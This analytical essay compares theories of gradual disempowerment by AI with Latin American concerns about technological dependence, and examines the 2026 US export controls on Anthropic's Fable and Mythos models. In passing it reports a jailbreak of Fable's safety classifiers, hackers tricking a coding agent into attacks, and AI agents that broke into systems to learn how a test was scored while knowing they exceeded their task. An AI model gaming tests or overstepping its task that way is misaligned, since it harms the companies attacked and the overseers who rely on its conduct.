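Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of the economy, the culture and the state even if no oligarch, or any other person or machine, set out to take it from them. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for this slow loss of human influence as AI makes human participation unnecessary.

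Their reasoning starts with two reasons these systems serve people tolerably well today. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. The second reason is, in their view, more important. For over a century about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, which gives workers money to spend and companies a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work, most of that money stops going to workers. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human oversight will be slower than its competitors and may not survive.

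The state also becomes less dependent on its citizens. Political scientists have long observed that governments funded by oil can neglect the public because they don't need its taxes. A government funded by AI profits would be in the same position, and it could also replace police who might refuse an order with automated systems. In culture, the authors argue, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out because it eventually ran out of them. AI systems that produce and spread ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

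People might use one system to correct another, for instance by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues respond that citizens would then rely on the state for their income just as the state stopped relying on them. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

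*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) criticises, from within the field, the idea that humans could gradually lose power to AI. Davidson, who co-wrote the coup paper, accepts that wages may vanish but notes that some people will still own companies, land and shares. AI advisers could invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned themselves. He therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. If developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, he finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would lose power too, because they could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to be pushed aside. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration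 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He based this on a couple of days' reading and calls his notes very rough.

Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that people often keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say over it. AI systems working for a ministry might likewise serve the institution instead of the minister nominally in charge. Another participant objected that English kings did not drift out of power, since one was executed and another was deposed. That history looks more like the violent takeover that other safety advocates fear.

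Another of the paper's authors argued in the same exchange that leaders might knowingly give up long-term control in return for a century of wealth and power, and that anyone who refused would have trouble keeping up with those who accepted. Davidson thinks the leaders could cooperate because there are so few of them. The co-author answered that even people who gain from cooperating may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson conceded that ordinary competition could push people to hand decisions to AI systems that are not well enough aligned. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a small elite would keep its power after most people had lost theirs, and it matters less to people who would be outside that elite anyway.

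Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. Scenarios of this kind include many feedback loops that make matters worse but hardly any in which people organise against what is happening. They extend present trends and treat society as something that technology acts upon. But people respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Serious conflict over AI could therefore break out well before the technology can do what people fear.

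This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment would be smooth, but it is weaker against the claim that disempowerment could happen, because Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Whether resistance succeeds probably depends mainly on timing. A general strike is powerful as long as the economy needs workers, so people who recognise the danger early have far better prospects than those who recognise it late. Davidson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the slow pace of disempowerment, and would leave most of the work until the problem is easier to see.

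### A single winner or too many hands

Safety advocates disagree about how widely AI can safely be shared. Hadshar and her colleagues fear a single winner most, so they propose spreading access to powerful systems. Others worry more about access itself. If a model could help a small group build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, each independent organisation given access would add another chance for misuse.

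Hacking provides evidence for the second group. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, with a few successes. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They also report that in government tests, the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that its developer can no longer recall, did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. But the hackers in 2025 used a closed American product, so keeping the parameters private did not prevent the attack, although it did allow Anthropic to detect it.

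Hugging Face's experience supports the case against keeping capable models with a few companies. When its staff tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models, they were blocked by safety filters that could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Under a rule that kept every capable model with a few companies, Hugging Face would have had to wait for one of them to grant an exception. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and recommends that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

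Concentration might also reduce racing, since a single project would have no competitors. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that concentrated power would lower other AI risks among the main arguments against working on power concentration. But a coup could also make loss of control more likely, because people using AI to seize power would have to trust it with enormous authority while excluding the humans who might have checked it. Which effect is larger depends on how hard alignment is, and researchers don't agree on that.

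### People outside the frontier countries

People in countries without frontier developers appear in these texts mainly as bystanders. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the American economy triples by 2035 while other nations stagnate, and a US council of officials and executives decides which countries receive help with AI. The story follows the struggle inside that council, and the other countries have no active role. Her article still counts their people among the losers, because it defines the danger as the political disempowerment of almost everyone.

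Kulveit and colleagues discuss countries that forgo the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in charge. They fear that the strongest economies would then be those with the most disempowered populations, and call for international coordination. They treat staying out as a choice, and say less about a country that uses AI heavily but owns little of it. Its workers could lose their wages to foreign systems whose profits its government cannot easily tax, leaving it with the problems of an oil state but without the oil money. Davidson also says little about such countries. He names the United States, China, the EU and the Middle East as possible competing blocs with their own AI, then adds "others?" in brackets.

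The coup argument bears most directly on such countries, although its safeguards are mainly for developers and the governments that oversee them. 80,000 Hours mentions that foreign adversaries might exploit hidden loyalties in military AI. An army that imports its systems would be especially exposed, because it could test how they behave but might have no right to inspect how the supplier trained them. The independent audits that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose would help such an army only if the auditors were also accountable to it, or at least shared their findings with it.

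## The case that both groups describe one problem

Both groups have reason to worry about an army that cannot inspect the AI systems it imports. Some writers go further and argue that dependence and catastrophe are one problem that the two groups describe in different terms.

### One worry on two timescales

A Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin American work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 makes this case most directly. The researcher finds little common ground between the two groups on sudden takeovers but much on gradual disempowerment. Latin Americans have written for decades about economies that run on imported technology and governments that keep their formal powers while the real decisions move abroad. On this view, the sovereignty critics describe the early years of a process and the safety advocates describe its end, so the two accounts are compatible.

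The researcher describes three ways people in the region respond to AI risk. Some "fit in" by joining laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in rich countries. Others "build parallel" because they believe a country cannot shape what it does not possess. The clearest example is LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, for which the researcher could find no systematic safety tests. The researcher prefers to "reshape", which means adapting foreign methods to the region and producing something that foreigners need in return.

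Brazilians call this *antropofagia*, or cannibalism. The modernist writer Oswald de Andrade and his circle used the term in the 1920s for the idea that Brazilian artists should devour European culture and make something of their own from it, rather than imitate or refuse it. The researcher's best technical example is MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás that uses a method from abroad to try to provoke models into abusing minority groups in English and Portuguese. Whether a model refuses can depend heavily on which group the request targets, and any developer can use that result.

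The Rio de Janeiro think tank CEBRI and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio propose a Brazilian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Opportunities, which would give technical advice without taking over the work of existing regulators. The proposal adapts the idea of an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises government on their risks, to a country that mostly uses models developed abroad.

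People who don't particularly fear catastrophe also recommend adapting foreign ideas. The economist Levy Yeyati, in *Regulating AI on Latin America's Terms*, warns that the region could become a "regulatory colony" of Silicon Valley and Brussels, and wants it to adjust international frameworks to local needs. Agreement on *antropofagia* is therefore weak evidence that the two worries are the same, and the other two postures count somewhat against the idea. A Brazilian who moves to a laboratory in London may reduce the risk of catastrophe without making Brazil any less dependent, while LatamGPT may reduce dependence but do little for safety.

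### A common opponent

Three years earlier, *We are fighting a shared battle* (Deogin, 2023) tried to reconcile safety advocates with the field of AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased software. Deogin argues that nearly all the harms either side fears come from the power of a few companies to make decisions for everyone else without oversight. On this view, it matters little whether current models are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence, because the same companies would be responsible either way. Deogin wants both sides to work together to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and bring the companies under public scrutiny, through measures such as competition law, liability for harmful outputs and limits on compute. Deogin cites solar geoengineering as a precedent, saying that much smaller coalitions delayed that technology for at least a decade.

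One reader replied that the size of the harm does matter. Crude models may do only modest harm, and their benefits may outweigh it, just as wind farms can be worth building even though they harm some wildlife. Deogin answered that the essay was meant for people who already think the risks are too high. That is fair, but it leaves out much of Latin America's sovereignty debate. Llinás, the ECLAC official, wants the region to buy technology on better terms, and the directors of the regional AI index want faster adoption. Neither position is a reason to join a campaign to halt research.

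National borders also play almost no part in Deogin's argument. Deogin puts a Californian and a Bolivian on the same side against the companies, while accepting that the less powerful suffer more. A sovereignty critic would point out that only the Californian can vote for legislators with authority over those companies.

### Dependence as a safety risk

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) bring the two concerns together by defining AI safety to cover ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as technical failures and existential risks. They argue that Africa has every reason to care about sovereignty because foreign powers have long undermined it, and they list external influence among the continent's AI risks. Their examples include Huawei's plan to invest 430 million dollars in African data centres and Microsoft's cloud partnership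 with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates.

Only 26.8% of African states with available data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and none had a safety institute. Proposed remedies include an African safety institute, an annual forum under the African Union, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, policy that starts from the rights of the people most exposed to harm, and more public education about AI.

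A broad definition is useful because an institute with this mandate could examine a cloud contract as well as a dangerous model, but it does not show that the two risks have the same cause. Segun and colleagues take their categories from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which separates malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. They put external influence under malicious use, alongside election deepfakes and police surveillance, which suggests that someone is exerting it deliberately. Gradual disempowerment would fit much better under systemic risks, since it can happen without anyone intending it.

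### A tax ministry, stage by stage

An invented case shows how far the two theories agree. A tax ministry in a mid-sized Latin American country collects $20 billion a year and employs 2,000 inspectors, who choose which returns to examine and how much extra tax to charge. The ministry rents a frontier model from an American company to help them.

In the first year the model only ranks returns by how suspicious they look. A theorist of dependence would already want to read the contract and find out whether the ministry could move its software to another supplier. A theorist of disempowerment would be less worried at this stage, because the ministry still needs the inspectors to do its work.

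By the fourth year the model writes the assessments and the inspectors approve nearly all of them. The ministry stops replacing people who retire, and the few recruits never learn to build a case from a company's raw accounts. Both theories predict this loss of skill and treat it as serious because, when the model produces a strange assessment, nobody at the ministry can tell whether it has detected a clever fraud or made a mistake.

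When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier raises the price from 20 million dollars a year to 40 million. The ministry will pay if a year without the model would cost it 5% of its revenue, or a billion dollars. Both theories describe a loss of bargaining power here. Critics of dependence focus on the power the ministry loses to the supplier, while theorists of disempowerment focus on the power lost by the inspectors within the ministry. There were once 2,000 inspectors, who could have gone on strike or refused a president's order to harass a newspaper owner with audits. Only 300 are left, and their refusal would stop very little.

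In the tenth year a new government wants to return to human inspectors. Under both theories this would be hard, because it would have to recruit and train them while revenue fell. The critic of dependence sees the obstacle as mostly the cost, and thinks a determined government could accept a few bad years. Kulveit and colleagues fear a later stage in which ministers rely on AI for advice and on AI companies for revenue, and voters have little left to bargain with. The country might still be able to afford the change then, but nobody with the power to order it would have much reason to.

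Suppose the government instead switches to an equally good model that a state company has built and runs at home. The foreign supplier can no longer raise the price, and no foreign government can order it to cut off service. The country no longer depends on a foreign supplier for this model, but the ministry still has only 300 inspectors, and they still cannot check the assessments. The president may even find it easier to go after the newspaper owner, because a state company now operates the model.

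The government could also keep the foreign model but hire more inspectors and have them decide a fifth of the cases without it. That would preserve the inspectors' skills and some of their power to refuse. The ministry would still depend on the American company, though somewhat less, because it could operate longer without the service.

### Who gains

The theories differ most over who benefits. Under dependence, the foreign supplier collects the higher fee and its home government gains a means of pressure. Gradual disempowerment may benefit no one in the long run. The supplier's own managers might leave pricing and contracts to their models, its workers might lose their wages, and in time the people of California might have as little influence as anyone else. In that case, the supplier the critics oppose would also be a victim, though it would be harmed later than others.

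Davidson expects a small elite to keep its power if alignment is solved. This is closer to the sovereignty critics' view, since on present trends most of that elite would live outside Latin America. The Brazilian researcher may therefore have picked the less suitable half of the safety literature by comparing dependence to gradual disempowerment. Both happen slowly, but dependence also has winners and losers, as extreme power concentration would.

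Another weakness of the idea of two timescales is that dependence is not simply an early stage of disempowerment, since either can exist without the other. Brazil's public bodies rely heavily on foreign technology, but they still need their officials. The United States could lose human control of its economy to entirely American AI systems.

The more modest claim that dependence makes disempowerment harder to resist is easier to defend. A ministry that cannot alter a model may be unable to insist on a human decision where it matters. Ebner (2026) gives this some support at the regional level in *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety*, listing dependence on foreign technology firms among the reasons Latin American countries are unlikely to converge quickly on AI governance. The other reasons include political uncertainty, fragmented institutions and a shortage of resources.

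### Latin American essays that join the two

Latin American writers linked the race between AI companies to dependence well before 2026. El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia*, from about 2023, describes the contest between Google and Microsoft as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In July 2026, AI agents attacked other companies' systems, which gave commentators a new reason to make the connection.

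In *IA*, the Argentine sociologist Halperín (2026) treats what he calls the "uprising" of the bots as a symptom of anomie, a breakdown of shared rules. He finds the same breakdown in Washington. Early in the year, the Pentagon pressed its contractors to loosen limits on the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and punished Anthropic for refusing. In July, after their models had attacked other companies, Anthropic and OpenAI asked the same government to intervene.

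Halperín then turns to the trade agreements that the United States signed with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala in early 2026. In his reading, they guarantee American companies access to digital markets and the free transfer of personal data, with no matching duties on the American side. If any of the four countries tried to regulate manipulative corporate practices, it could expect a complaint about discriminatory barriers. Brazil, which signed no such agreement, faced an American trade investigation from July 2025 and tariffs a year later, partly over its rules on digital commerce and electronic payments. In Latinoamérica 21's *AI*, the English version of the essay, Halperín calls for a restored multilateral order modeled on the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.

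Halperín is right that weak international rules leave Latin America exposed to both dangers, but his examples differ in the same way as the two theories. American negotiators wanted the terms they obtained, whereas there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. A trade tribunal could rule on tariffs against Brazil, but it is hard to see what it could do about an agent that breaks into a server to learn how a test is scored. Halperín also suggests that the models lack the inner restraints people acquire growing up. METR's evidence points to a slightly different failing, since the agents knew they were exceeding their task.

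Rodríguez (2026), in *La IA no se rebeló*, argues that AI has only learned to get around the rules, not revolted, and that Latin America is exposed because it lacks controls and regulation. Burch (2026), in *The Power to Hack Minds*, came close to the theory of gradual disempowerment in May, before the incidents. She cites studies finding that current AI systems undermine universities, law, journalism and democracy by eroding experience, cutting decisions short and isolating people from one another. But Burch also calls AI an instrument of social control by large technology corporations, so in her account the damage serves their interests.

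Davidzon (2026) makes an argument about individuals in *Ni apagar las máquinas ni dejar que nos apaguen*. She reports a study of people who gave up their phones for ten-day meditation retreats. Her team surveyed 251 participants beforehand and 48 of them again a week afterwards. Two thirds knew that app designers try to keep them hooked, but six in ten of those who knew felt that they, not the design, were making the decisions. Davidzon concludes that knowledge can give a false sense of control, and that people need to recover the pause for thought before acting.

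She acknowledges that the sample does not represent the general population. The survey also cannot show that the six in ten were wrong, since some of them may really have been in control. Still, what she describes could easily happen in the tax ministry, where an inspector who approves nearly every assessment may believe that the decisions are his own. A Brazilian app could have the same effect as an American one.

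Davidzon wants to protect what she calls "cognitive sovereignty", the phrase that Degaut and Cademartori use for a nation's access to AI. 421's *What Is Cognitive Sovereignty?* applies it to a person, a community or a nation. Such a broad term makes the concerns seem more alike than they are. A person who checks a phone too often and a country under an embargo have both lost some autonomy, but a guaranteed supply of American models would help only the country.

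One Argentine proposal tries to address both concerns with a single institution. Cardozo (2026) writes for the AIEONME Foundation, a think tank founded in February 2026 in the lithium-mining province of Jujuy. AIEONME's *The Glasswing Trilogy* is named after the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Mythos, and treats that programme as the start of a two-tier world. It proposes a Latin American institute to test frontier models, with the region trading lithium for compute. The plan would give safety advocates more testing and sovereignty critics a stronger position if the trade worked, but that is doubtful because lithium goes mainly into batteries and AI companies are not its main buyers.

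### What the likeness proves

The similarity is most useful as evidence about how institutions behave. Brazil's experience with cloud suppliers shows that public bodies can come to depend on a supplier through a series of sensible decisions and then find it very expensive to leave. This makes the early steps of gradual disempowerment more believable than theory alone could, but it provides almost no evidence about the later steps, in which wages disappear and governments no longer need their citizens. Sovereignty critics can learn from the disempowerment argument that a ministry can lose control of its decisions even to a system that its own country owns.

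Even the writers who connect the two concerns recommend very different responses. Deogin would slow or halt research, Segun and colleagues would build an African institute, and Halperín would rebuild the multilateral system. Two officials in the tax ministry could agree completely about how it lost control, yet one might advise the minister to get a national model as soon as possible and the other to leave fewer decisions to any model.

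## Does safety require keeping advanced AI in few hands?

An official who wants a national model for the tax ministry assumes that a mid-sized country should have capable AI of its own. Many safety advocates doubt that such a country should have the most capable systems, and this is where they and the sovereignty critics disagree most. A model that helps a Chilean bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. If that ability is dangerous enough, it may be safest to limit it to a small group, which would probably include few people in Latin America.

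### Three answers

Some people would restrict dangerous capabilities to a few trusted users. Anthropic does this with Mythos, which it reserves for selected organisations that use it to secure software, while selling the public a version with heavy safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that the law sets out a transparent and fair process. Restriction can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers learn to find them, but somebody has to decide who counts as trusted.

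Others would spread control so that nobody can dominate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their best systems with several independent bodies, such as a legislature or a court. Sovereignty critics would add other countries to that list, and supporters of open-weight models would let anyone have a copy. These proposals involve very different amounts of sharing, so a safety advocate can want the US Congress to have the best models and still oppose letting everyone download them.

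The remaining answer is that nobody should build such systems, at least for now. Deogin's campaign to halt research and the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause are examples of this position. A halt avoids the difficulty of choosing trusted users, but it would need the agreement of the United States and China, and inspectors with the power to enter data centres. A Latin American country would also give up benefits because of a danger it had done little to create.

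### The order of June 2026

The best evidence on how restriction works in practice comes from the American order on Anthropic's models. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting AI companies to work voluntarily with the government before releasing their most advanced models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

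Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful.

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a jailbreak, or a way past these safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive then had tense calls with several senior officials. One official later told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate and used export controls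 only as a last resort.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreigner in any country could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, which limits what the episode can prove. Fable had been on sale for three days, too short a time for any ministry to have rebuilt its systems around it, and most customers could go back to the older model the same evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned of a less visible risk, because some business software calls a model through another company's product or switches automatically to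 the newest version. A firm in Monterrey might lose a sales tool without having known that the tool used Fable. A similar order against a model that customers had relied on for two years would do far more damage.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Anthropic said it could now supply Mythos to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, at the government's request, another developer limited the first release of its new models to partners it had named to the government, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So for a few days the United States had something close to a list of approved users for the most capable models.

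The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Published accounts differ slightly on the dates. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the order as in force from 12 to 30 June, or eighteen days. The title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, therefore rounds down. Mayer Brown says the exemptions came one week after the order, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

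### Whether the order made anyone safer

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also told the government in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely good. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reported that these abilities were not cutting-edge. If they were right, the order took a useful tool from defenders for eighteen days while attackers could still use other models.

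The government's best defence is that it had to decide quickly and with incomplete information. Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for wide release. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. And if outsiders needed only three days to find a narrow way past Fable's safeguards, somebody might soon have found a broad one.

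Some observers suspected another motive. In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Dean Ball, a former official in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would deny American models to Britain. The suspicion remains unproven, but it matters because the argument for restriction depends on whoever controls access using that control for safety.

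Ball also guessed that some people who fear extinction from AI would welcome the order because it might slow development. Anthropic itself opposed the order. Lutnick's letter limited who could use two finished models but left the company free to train the next one, so it did little for anyone who wants to stop development. It might have slowed the industry indirectly by making new models less profitable, but eighteen days was too short for that.

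Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. Scores would be based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale could prevent another hasty shutdown. But the named companies are all American, and Anthropic has promised the US government early access for testing, while Brazil's security agencies would learn the score afterwards.

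### From chips to access

The US government had controlled AI chips for years before it tried to control access to a model. The Biden administration took an intermediate step in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips more or less freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced the tightest limits. All other countries could have "limited quantities", according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

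None of the eighteen allies was in Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and most of their neighbours were in the middle group, while Cuba and Venezuela were among the embargoed countries. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) describes the quotas for the middle group as unprecedented. The quotas limited the total processing performance of the chips a country received, not their number, so a quota that covered 10,000 chips would cover only 2,500 that were four times as fast. Each country also had its own quota, so a shared Latin American computing centre would have had to fit within its host country's quota.

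The rule was also the first to control model weights, or parameters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations in training, which only the largest models reached. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could still send such weights to most of the world without a licence. An American cloud company could therefore put a frontier model in its own data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could obtain the weights. This made some sense for security, because the US government can hold an American company responsible for a theft. The rule also pushed countries in the middle group towards renting, the arrangement that sovereignty critics most dislike.

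Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models. A licence is of little use for a file that anyone can already download. The rule therefore restricted only closed models, even though their developers can watch for misuse and developers of open-weight models cannot. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and chose not to enforce it in the meantime.

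Lutnick's letter went further than the rule by treating the model itself as controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. A customer in Bogotá who asks Fable a question receives only the answer; the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said such remote use of software was not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power to do so.

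Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about such services, but they found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls, but that did not settle whether they had been lawful.

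The change from restricting chips to restricting model access is serious for a country that rents its AI. If Washington stops selling chips to Peru, the chips already in Lima keep working for years and Peru's government has time to look for others, whereas if Washington cuts off access to a model, the service ends the same day.

Sovereignty critics also have different reasons to object to the Diffusion rule and the June order. The rule put Latin America in a lower group than Canada and Japan, but governments could read it and plan around it. The order applied to every foreign country alike and came without warning. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex but more predictable than what replaced them.

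### Reactions in Latin America

Within days, the Latin American press was treating the shutdown as a story about dependence. On 13 June, the Chilean public broadcaster reported in 24horas' *Anthropic suspende a nivel global sus modelos de IA Fable 5* (2026) that the shutdown had reopened the debate on technological sovereignty and the fragility of the AI supply chain. Two days later, Brunelli's *Governo dos EUA restringe acesso a modelos avançados de IA* (2026), published on a Brazilian website for accountants, said the order had revived concern about companies' reliance on foreign technology. Jornal do Commercio's *EUA proíbem acesso de estrangeiros a novas IAs da Anthropic* (2026), a news agency report, instead stressed the ban on foreigners and Anthropic's view that there had been a misunderstanding.

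Chile's government moved closer to Washington during the same weeks. On 26 June its ambassador signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to data centres and models. The alliance, which began with nine members in December 2025, now grew to twenty-four. Chile, which exports copper and lithium, hoped for better access to the technology made with them, according to *Dependencia consciente* (Amigo, 2026), an analysis for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab.

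Amigo calls the result a paradox because Chile gained a seat where countries would discuss access to frontier models and immediately learned that the seat guaranteed nothing. He dates the order to a few days after the signing, but it came two weeks before. This makes Chile look less naive, since its ambassador signed while the restriction on Fable was still in force. But governments prepare such accessions well in advance, so the signature is poor evidence of what Chilean officials thought about the order.

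Amigo wants Chile to stay in the alliance but recommends what he calls conscious dependence, in which the country accepts that it will rely on somebody and bargains over the terms, starting with advance notice of any suspension. He would also make a senior national security body responsible for responding to suspensions, a job that now falls to two ministries and the cybersecurity agency. His reaction is milder than that of the Brazilian writers Degaut and Cademartori, who compared the shutdown to an embargo.

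European politicians made much the same complaint as the Latin American commentators, because the order made no exception for Washington's closest allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight", and a former British armed forces minister complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. But the European Commission had already proposed measures to build up the EU's chips, cloud and AI on a scale that no Latin American government could match alone.

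### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model protects a ministry against another such order, because the ministry can keep its copy. For the same reason, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot take the model back. Anthropic could fix Fable's safeguards for every user within three weeks, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

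The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American testing bodies supports arguments on both sides. A sovereignty critic can point out that a country cut off from American models would still have a capable system. Woodward and Rogoyski also draw the less comfortable conclusion that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish.

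Kimi K3 got through the simulated company network in only one of ten attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a similar simulation cost about £65 with the best public models of early 2026, so ten would cost about £650. Ten trials are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely, and real networks have people monitoring them. The British centre found that current models generate a lot of conspicuous activity when they attack and are fairly easy to detect.

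The testers published their assessment four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could describe the risk, but neither government had authority over a release in China. Advocates of restriction who want to stop such models therefore have to persuade Beijing or Moonshot, and American export controls on closed models don't apply to them. The controls may even increase demand for Chinese models, since every shutdown gives customers a reason to keep a copy of another model.

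It would help if developers could remove a model's ability to hack and leave the rest. A country that wants to translate textbooks or sort court files does not need a model that can write cyberattacks. Anthropic's experience suggests that this separation is difficult in programming, because its new classifier catches the dangerous technique only by also interrupting more ordinary work. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Separation looks easier for translation, and a model well behind the frontier could serve as a country's backup for most public services.

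Latin American governments have a particular reason to take the danger seriously. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. A persistent, low-budget attacker with a downloaded model could reach targets like the Brazilian federal organisations that auditors found lacking in basic security. These organisations could close many of the gaps without waiting for the dispute over open weights to be settled.

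Open weights also do not remove the need for hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten processors with 140 gigabytes of memory each to run. A large ministry could afford that, but a small municipality would probably rent the capacity from a cloud company, quite possibly an American one.

### Relying on China instead

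The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so this insurance creates another dependence. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in early 2025, the economist Levy Yeyati and his colleague Soledad Guilera wrote in Americas Quarterly's *DeepSeek Reveals Latin America's AI Crossroads* that it could make the region more self-reliant or merely replace one foreign supplier with another. They warned that a region too reliant on Chinese AI could face restrictions similar to the US chip sanctions against China.

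The risks of using the Chinese model depend heavily on how a country runs it. If Peruvian officials use an app hosted on servers in China, the supplier can read their questions and end the service, just as an American company could. The supplier can do neither if they run a downloaded copy in Lima. Levy Yeyati and Guilera's concern that Latin America would supply raw data to Beijing therefore applies mainly to the app. Their other concern, that a model trained mostly on Chinese material may carry a foreign view of the world, also applies to the downloaded copy, as does the fear of hidden loyalties.

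China also has no obligation to keep releasing its best models. Moonshot cannot take back Kimi K3, but it could keep its next model private to earn more from it or because Beijing tells it to. Without updates, a copy of K3 would lose value faster for some uses than for others. It would translate a school textbook as well in 2029 as it does now, but it might be nearly worthless as a defence against hackers within a year or two, because attackers would be using better models.

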